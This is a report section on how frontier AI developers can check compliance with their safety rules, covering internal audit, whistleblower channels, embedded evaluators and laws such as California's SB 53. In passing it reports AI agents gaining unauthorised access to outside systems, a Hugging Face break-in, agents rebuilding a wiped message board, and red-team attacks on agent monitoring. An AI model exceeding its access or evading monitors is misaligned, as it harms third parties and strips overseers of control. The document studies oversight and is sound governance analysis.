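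Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reported that Pachocki, who had proposed the limits in an essay a week earlier, gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal is still too vague for an engineer to build a check from, as is the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

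OpenAI also did not say who would enforce the thresholds or what would happen to a company that crossed one early. Amodei's proposals from the same day rely on legislation, with outside testing and a regulator that could block a release. A purely private agreement might also be illegal. UA.News notes that competitors who agree to slow down together could look like a cartel, and reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

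Any agreement would also have to specify what the other developers may do when one breaks it. If a rival released a High-capability model past a shared threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's existing competitor clause could allow OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards.

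## Checking compliance through audits and staff reports

A company's own rules need someone to check that staff follow them, just as industry-wide limits would need someone to check each developer. The invented waiver log contained nine exceptions because staff asked for permission each time. A launch team that skipped the tests without asking would leave no entry in the log, and the company would learn of the breach only if someone looked for it or a colleague reported it.

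### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide this work using the three lines model. The teams that build and sell the product are the first line and are responsible for the risks it creates. Specialists in fields such as risk, compliance and security are the second line. They help those teams and challenge them when they handle a risk badly. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both groups and reports to the board instead of the chief executive.

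In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that AI developers should have an internal audit team that reports to the board. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust the risk officer's methods, which is why auditors call themselves the board's "eyes and ears". Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, had to ask for documentation of the joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety board's GPT-4 approvals herself, but an internal auditor could have checked them routinely.

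In the Thursday case, the product manager and the deployment engineer are responsible for the risk of the launch. The safety researchers and the policy employee are specialists who test, advise and sometimes refuse. The company has no internal auditor, so nobody checks whether the specialists do their jobs properly.

Policy staff shouldn't fill that gap, because they wrote the rules. If an engineer read "each filter" as one filter of each type, a policy employee who knows the intended meaning would probably blame the engineer's carelessness, whereas an auditor might notice that the sentence allows both readings. Policy staff may also have approved the launch file, and would then be auditing their own decision. They can still help by explaining to the auditor what each rule is for.

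Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has duties in more than one line of defense. The RSO approves launches and receives reports of breaches, and Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, also owns some of the risk because he leads research. The policy requires regular internal reviews of how the company implements it, but it doesn't specify who conducts them or who reads the results.

### What an internal audit would cost

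Schuett found no public sign that any leading developer had an internal audit function. If Anthropic lists its shares on the New York Stock Exchange, the exchange's rules will require it to set one up within a year. Auditors at listed companies spend much of their time on financial controls, though, so the board would have to add the safety framework to their audits.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits by what the auditors examine. The ratings below are the paper's judgements, not measurements. The questions apply them to the Thursday rule.

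| What auditors examine | A question about the Thursday rule | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its filters | Do the filters stop a skilled attacker? | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it | Can an engineer alter a test record? | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Decisions and approvals | Did the right person sign before the launch? | Slowly | Low | Low |

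Schuett's most practical worry is that few people know both auditing and AI. According to the table, this shortage matters most for audits of the model itself. An auditor from a bank could check signatures and permissions within weeks of starting, and could hire specialists to examine the filters. Gomez and colleagues favour a similar mixture, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff brings in outside experts and decides how much sensitive information each one sees. Auditors who see more do better work, but each could also leak a trade secret or lose a laptop that contains one.

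Audits also take up the time of the people whose work they examine. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit would plausibly have found flaws in the company's methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks such a delay is worthwhile, but an executive with a competitor close behind may disagree. Auditing past launches avoids the delay, but the results can come too late to be useful. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover three or four launches, and some of those models might already be obsolete.

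A board should worry most about capture, where executives gain influence over the auditor who is checking them. Executives can't formally give orders to an auditor who reports to the board, but they can delay handing over documents, complain about the auditor's tone or hint at an attractive job opening. Schuett describes independence as a continuing struggle for every internal audit team and recommends using outside auditors as well. The board can also appoint the head of audit and set their pay, the same protection that the Thursday rule gives the head of evaluations.

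The evidence that these checks work comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Nobody has tested the effect at an AI developer.

### Auditing the Thursday rule

Suppose the company hires an auditor, who begins with the rule that no model above the threshold ships until all ten filters have passed on that exact version.

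The auditor first finds the wording that applied on each launch date. If the company amended the rule in June, the auditor judges a May launch by the May text. The auditor also lists every clause the company has removed since the last audit and checks that the board approved the removal, because otherwise a company could pass every audit by deleting the rules it was about to break.

The auditor next needs a list of the releases the rule covers, and shouldn't get it from the launch team, whose log may be incomplete. The team's log contains 21 launches, but the servers that answer customers' requests have a record of running 23 model versions. One of the two extra versions is an old model that an on-call engineer restored for a night, which is harmless. The other has new weights, though the team had described it as a minor update.

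The auditor then collects evidence directly from systems that engineers can't edit, such as evaluation records that only safety researchers can write to. Even an honest product manager's spreadsheet is a poor substitute, because someone has already chosen what to include.

Testing the evidence is mostly routine. For each launch, the auditor compares the hash of the model that customers received with the hash in the test records, checks that the tests finished before the release, and confirms that an authorized person signed. The auditor also checks that each waiver ended on time and might ask a researcher from outside the launch team to rerun one filter test, since a complete file can contain a wrong result.

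| Finding | Grade | Repair, and how the auditor confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| A model with new weights shipped as a minor update, with no filter tests | Severe | Release program demands test records for any new weights; auditor tries to ship an untested copy to a dummy server |
| Launch 20's waiver expired with four filters untested, and the model stayed online | Severe | Release program withdraws models when waivers expire; auditor watches the next expiry |
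| A deputy signed two records without a written appointment | Moderate | Head of evaluations appoints deputies in writing; auditor checks the next ten signatures |
| One waiver gives its reason as "timing" | Minor | Form requires a specific cause; auditor reads the next five forms |

The grade should depend on the harm a breach could have caused, because nearly every finding looks minor if it is judged only by the harm that occurred. Each repair needs an owner and a deadline. The auditor decides when the repair is complete, since the owner has an incentive to declare it finished too early. Late repairs go to the board, where someone may face consequences. In the agency condition, the board's response supplies part of the penalty, *L*, which the audit can't supply by itself.

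### How many changes to check

The company also makes about 400 smaller changes a year to its models' instructions and filter settings. Reading every file would keep an auditor busy for months, so the auditor takes a random sample. If 5% of changes break the rule, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one breach is

*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

If 5% of changes are breaches, the chance of finding at least one is about 64% in a sample of 20 changes and 95% in a sample of 59, by the same calculation as for the filters. If only 1% of changes are breaches, a sample of 59 would find one only about 45% of the time, and the auditor would again need about 299 changes for a 95% chance.

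A clean sample doesn't mean there were no breaches. If 12 of the 400 changes broke the rule, a random sample of 59 would include none of them about 14% of the time. The auditor should therefore report that the breach rate is probably below 5%, rather than "no issues found".

Sampling can deter people even when it misses most breaches. If an engineer breaks the rule once, the auditor has a 59 in 400 chance, or about 15%, of picking that change. That is slightly more than the 13% that was enough to deter a four-day shortcut in the earlier example. Deterrence requires that engineers not know in advance which changes the auditor will choose.

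The auditor should review all 21 major launches rather than a sample. If one launch was bad and the auditor checked five at random, they would miss it 76% of the time, and one untested model could do more harm than a hundred careless edits to instructions. Reading 21 files is manageable. The auditor should also review every use of the emergency route around the release gate, because anyone who wanted to avoid the tests would probably use it.

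Software makes it easier to check every change. A program can match hashes for all 400 changes overnight, so the auditor can spend their time judging whether the explanations in a sample of files make sense. Anthropic ran a search of this kind after the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each of the first three incidents took up one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

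### What reviews have found

The most detailed list of breaches from any developer is probably still the one Anthropic published in October 2024, after its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance and a more flexible policy. It changed or clarified the wording of the rule in three of the four cases, and mainly changed its practice in the fourth, which involved gaps in its testing techniques. Rewording the rules may have been reasonable, since some of the old wording was ambiguous. But one team had finished its evaluations three days late, and an internal auditor would have wanted someone outside that team to agree that the time limit was too short.

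All four shortfalls concerned model testing. Anthropic didn't publish how many requirements it had checked, so readers can't tell whether it found no shortfalls in its security and reporting duties or didn't check them.

Since that month, the policy has also called for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. Two years have passed, long enough for two reviews, but no result seems to be public. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish one, and the company may have commissioned the reviews and kept them private. Publishing a short summary would take very little effort and would show whether the reviews took place.

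A weak argument can also pass a procedural review. METR (2026) examined the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR was criticizing the reasoning, not showing that the risk was high. Anthropic could have followed every step in its procedure for writing the report and still deserved this criticism.

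Outsiders without special access can compare versions of a policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define "warning sign evaluations" for the next safety level before it trained models at the third level, ASL-3. The later policy set broad thresholds for that next level but contained no such detailed evaluations. A company spokesperson answered that Anthropic couldn't change its commitments at will, because amendments had to go through a defined process that ended with the board. Both the article and the spokesperson could be right. The list of removed clauses matters because an auditor who used only the later text would have found no breach.

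Anthropic (2026) also publishes its own account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, including those it shares with other companies. An auditor could test the claims in it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) independently scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies got zero.

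Those scores are based only on what the companies had disclosed. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would get the same score as one that left its weights unprotected. The study is a good measure of how much outsiders can verify, but it doesn't reliably show how well companies protect their weights.

An audit can also show the importance of something a company has already seen. OpenAI's audit in July 2026 explained the unauthorised traffic that engineers had noticed in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that when OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents were using and wiped their message board, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. An audit finding should therefore stay open until someone has checked that the repair works, which takes more than a few days without a recurrence.

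Auditors also need to test the controls themselves. In October 2026, METR (2026) reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. An audit that checked only whether monitoring was switched on would have missed them.

### Staff who report a breach

In the Thursday case, the policy employee knows by Tuesday that half the tests are missing, whereas an auditor arrives months after the launch. In ordinary business, employees like this one catch more than auditors do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations* found that tips had exposed 43% of the fraud cases it studied and internal audit 14%. Fraud isn't the same as a skipped safety test, and the figures cover only detected frauds. Still, a developer that pays for auditors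 but neglects its reporting channel is probably spending its money badly.

Anthropic lets staff report a suspected breach of its policy anonymously or under their own names. The company must investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record. Its quarterly updates to the board cover all reports, including unfounded ones. If a confirmed report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board and may also tell the public.

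The company's duty to notify the board promptly begins only once it has confirmed a breach, and the policy sets no deadline for the investigation. A model could therefore be on sale for weeks before a director learned that someone had objected. A stronger rule would send the board any report about an imminent release on the day it arrived, marked as unverified.

According to AIWI's published analysis, Anthropic's separate policy on these reports covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles illegal conduct and other wrongdoing under policies it had not made public at the time. Staff of outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use the channel, which is sensible because they may see things that employees have stopped noticing. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, which hides the reporter's name but not the circumstances.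 If only four people knew that five filters were untested, the product manager could probably guess who reported it.

Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticize a company, in a way that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Retaliation is hard to prove when it is a dull assignment or a missed promotion. A year after each report that wasn't anonymous, the board could ask what has happened to the person who made it, which would take one person an afternoon.

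OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers staff to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI made public in 2024. The policy prohibits retaliation, provides an anonymous hotline and leaves staff free to go to the authorities. In the framework, OpenAI commits to investigating reported breaches and correcting those it confirms. Anthropic promises to give its board regular updates on such reports, but OpenAI's framework doesn't seem to include a similar promise. Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company.

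In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story, reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones.

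Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets. But whoever is right, an engineer who isn't sure what they may tell an evaluator will now probably say nothing. OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving staff a written list of what they may share and naming someone to answer questions about it the same day.

None of these channels would have helped much in May, when OpenAI's engineers saw the strange traffic, because people don't report a breach they haven't recognized. Aviation has a better model. Pilots in the United States can send confidential reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which looks for patterns across thousands of them, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report quickly. A developer could collect reports of unexplained incidents in the same way, without asking staff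 to accuse anyone.

### Evaluators with a desk inside

Staff and internal auditors both depend on the company for their pay, so outsiders are a useful check on them. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their results less reliable. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched AVERI, an auditing institute, in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI defines four levels of assurance in its framework and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

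In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But the Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report, based on two anonymous sources, that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

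Anthropic then reached an agreement with METR that comes fairly close to the promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

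OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The agreements are for short pilots. Evaluators have no access to Slack, where much of the company's daily discussion presumably happens, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to.

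| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Four months; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
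| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The restriction on staff conversations could keep important findings out of Apollo's report. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered a launch before the tests were finished. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't prove it from documents, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. Companies have a fair reason to want gossip kept out of a published report, but the rule gives OpenAI the most control over findings supported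 only by a witness.

Thezvi also points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Schuett warns that reviewers who don't coordinate can leave gaps while wearing out the board with reports, and OpenAI's arrangement may be an example. All four evaluators could do excellent work without ever opening a launch file. Transluce comes closest, since it and OpenAI plan a longer study in early 2027 that would include how test results influence release decisions. At Anthropic, METR's agreement covers "practices", so METR could probably look into a case like the Thursday launch if its access extends to the release records.

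The developers choose the evaluators, and in some cases pay them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and some evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. Anthropic's rules for those who review its Risk Reports bar organisations with a financial interest in the company. Accenture might not qualify under those rules, which Anthropic could also apply to embedded evaluators. Payment alone is less of a problem, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, although at American listed companies a committee of independent directors hires the accountants.

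No embedded evaluator seems to have the power to stop a training run or a launch, though evaluators can warn the company and, within limits, publish their findings. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. That is quick for careful work, but a review on that schedule would come far too late for a launch two days away. If an evaluator learned on Tuesday that five test records were missing, they could tell the product manager, but the manager already knows about the missing records.

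The evaluator would have more influence if they could report directly to the board. A developer could agree in advance that if an embedded evaluator reports in writing that safety evidence is missing, it will hold the release until the directors reply. The evaluator wouldn't need to judge the filters or persuade the chief executive, and the company would keep the final decision. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a rule, although both already have a body outside daily management that could receive the report.

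## Making commitments enforceable by law

A developer that promised to hold a release whenever an evaluator reported missing evidence could also withdraw the promise, since its chief executive can waive the company's own rules or have them rewritten. The chief executive couldn't waive the requirement if it were set by statute.

Suppose the company in the Thursday case is subject to California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The policy employee can point out that launching before the review is finished would violate the framework and therefore state law, and that the company would be liable no matter who approved the launch. They no longer have to persuade the product manager that the launch is unwise. The company's lawyers also have a reason to get involved, because professional rules ordinarily require a company lawyer who learns of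 a violation likely to do the company substantial harm to take it to a higher authority in the company, and if necessary to the board. The dispute can therefore reach the directors before the launch, which no developer's framework guarantees.

The chief executive can still go ahead, but would knowingly expose the company to a lawsuit with a written warning on file. Like a military lawyer's note, the warning raises both *p* and *L*.

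However, SB 53 gives legal force only to what the framework contains. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive accept remaining risk and reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so a launch over the group's objection might comply with the framework and therefore with this part of the law. The Thursday framework bars the launch until the safeguards pass review, so a lawyer would have a much stronger case that launching before then broke the law.

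### What the laws require

| Instrument | Main duty | Start | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
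| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce severe risks, test models, report serious incidents | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general | Give the SSC power to halt a release | October 2025 | No fixed fine | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
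| White House accord | Keep "robust internal controls" | September 2026 | None | Nobody |

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A promise about political persuasion would usually fall outside the act.

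Of the ten topics the framework has to cover, two matter most to policy staff: how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, and which governance practices ensure that staff carry out the framework. The developer decides what the framework says on each topic and can change it, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's May 2025 amendment, made eight days before a launch that depended on it, would probably have been lawful under SB 53.

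For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. If launching four days early would earn the company an extra $10 million, one such fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. A European fine on the same developer could reach $600 million, and the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of being fined the full amount were above about 1.7%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the California act doesn't define how many violations one bad launch would involve. Lawsuits also bring subpoenas and bad press and take up days of executives' time, all of which probably worry a rich company more than the California fine does.

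New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that prohibition, which was the only part of the bill that could have stopped a release regardless of what the company had promised.

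Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. An auditor could review the launch files, a job that none of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators currently has. Like other audits after the fact, these would work mainly by deterring violations.

### The European code and its four jobs

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the providers have promised to do so. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers. It can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which is the closest any of these laws comes to giving an outside body the right to stop a deployment.

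Providers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirements in some other way.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory proceeds with developing, releasing or using a model only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company sets its own criteria, but it has to explain them to the Commission's AI Office and send the office a report on each model, usually by the time of release. For the Thursday launch, someone would have to either tell the regulator that five filters were untested or leave that fact out of the report.

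The same chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs, and describes an allocation that the Commission will presume to be adequate:

| Job | Who holds it in the code's model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, with duties passed down to their managers |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
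| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. It makes the product manager's executive responsible for the risk of the launch, and it gives policy staff an ally of the same rank who has no launch targets. Anthropic's choice of Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 wouldn't fit the third row, because he also led research. Anthropic may have given the European role to someone else. Signatories can also use a different arrangement if they can defend it.

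The chapter also commits signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and compute. The Superalignment team was promised compute too, but had no regulator to complain to when it didn't receive it. The chapter's weak point is that none of the four jobs includes a veto. The risk executive could support and monitor well and still be unable to stop the head of product from going ahead with a launch.

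### Whom the duties fall on

SB 53 penalizes the company, not the engineer who ships an untested model or the manager who told them to. The company has to create consequences for its staff itself, using the gates, sign-off rights and performance reviews already discussed. Otherwise, the product manager gets credit for the launch while the fine comes out of the legal department's budget.

Fining engineers personally would be worse, since they usually have little say over the date. The case for holding executives personally liable is stronger. In a 2026 complaint over ChatGPT, Florida's Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to the state's residents. That suit relies on consumer protection and nuisance law and concerns the product's effects on users. None of the AI safety statutes in the table makes a chief executive personally liable for breaking the company's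 framework.

Under SB 53, a developer can't punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate that the company has broken the act, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. Since ignoring the framework breaks the act, the policy employee's email to their boss about the five missing test records would probably be protected. If the company later gave them a worse job and the employee showed that the email had contributed to the decision, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the email. That high standard removes much of the difficulty of proving retaliation.

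The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. OpenAI's directors should therefore see these reports, even though the Preparedness Framework doesn't commit the company to sharing them.

The act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Safety researchers clearly qualify, and most policy staff who work on the framework probably do. A deployment engineer may not, although California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report legal violations. Late amendments to the bill removed contractors from the act's protections, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The act also doesn't list outside evaluators among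 the protected recipients of disclosures, so it offers no obvious help to a researcher who tells METR or Apollo more than they are allowed to.

### OpenAI's undertakings and the White House accord

OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025, because its parent was a nonprofit and California and Delaware supervise charitable assets connected with their states. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, subject to conditions, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

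The undertakings keep the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) inside the nonprofit and let it require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. That goes further than Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. The undertakings also require the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

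OpenAI's chief executive can approve changes to the Preparedness Framework, but can't use them to remove the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, because OpenAI promised outsiders that the committee would have this power, and they could investigate or sue if OpenAI broke the promise. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes Bonta's agreement with OpenAI as binding. The committee is therefore the best place for policy staff to take a serious dispute about a launch.

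The committee doesn't have to use its power, though, and a launch can go ahead without its approval. Its part-time members also can't act on a problem unless they hear about it. Outsiders can't enforce the undertakings themselves. In a statement published by the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to assess whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments under the memorandum. There seems to be no published finding on that question.

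The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does much less, despite its grander appearance. Brockman signed for OpenAI and Amodei for Anthropic, alongside Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the document was described as a "statement of principles" under which the companies would voluntarily maintain internal controls. The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Still, an executive who signed it in front of the president may not want to be seen breaking it, and a policy employee can use that reluctance to argue for compliance.

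Voluntary promises can gain some legal force if a company tells customers that it keeps them. State and federal consumer laws prohibit deceptive statements, so a developer that advertised controls it didn't have could be sued. Such a case is hard to win if the promise is vague, because the company can usually argue that what it did fulfilled the promise.

The accord also reflects federal reluctance to regulate. CBS News noted that Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, but Congress could preempt it with a federal law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a comprehensive federal AI bill had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not passed by mid-November. Policy staff who rely on state law should track that bill's progress.

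### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said it was the first model to reach the High category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the launch.

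OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI's tests and internal experts, including the SAG, the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

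The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted the finding about autonomy, because OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that OpenAI had already subpoenaed the Midas Project during the company's legal fight with Musk. The group's founder said OpenAI demanded the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

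OpenAI's reading may be what its drafters intended, but a company shouldn't publish its interpretation of a safety rule on the same day as the launch that depends on it. Doing so is risky under SB 53, which excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but has no equivalent excuse for failing to follow the framework. A sincere misreading could therefore be a violation if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading.

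No court has had to choose. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and nine months later there seems to be no public finding, settlement or penalty. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for a breach of the framework, so *p* depends on that office's interest and expertise. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes the office's plan to add expertise by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

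### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major developer had identified.

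The choice of older laws makes sense given how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Most of the categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that the incident fit none of these categories. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some of them to incidents that caused actual harm.

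In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the act. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that it wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach a third party's security. OpenAI had just started requiring this monitoring internally, so a law would place the same requirement on its competitors. The request is self-interested, but granting it would also reduce *g*, because developers could no longer lawfully get ahead by skipping the monitoring.

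California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of the 80 incidents in which OpenAI reportedly admitted losing control of its agents counted as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe only $400,000. The total could be far higher, because California courts can count violations by the number of people misled, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct.

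An injunction would matter more to engineers. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants to force OpenAI to implement monitoring and secure testing environments. Such an order ordinarily binds both the company and employees who know about it, and anyone who knowingly defies it can be held in contempt. An engineer told to switch off a monitor could then refuse because they would personally risk contempt. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

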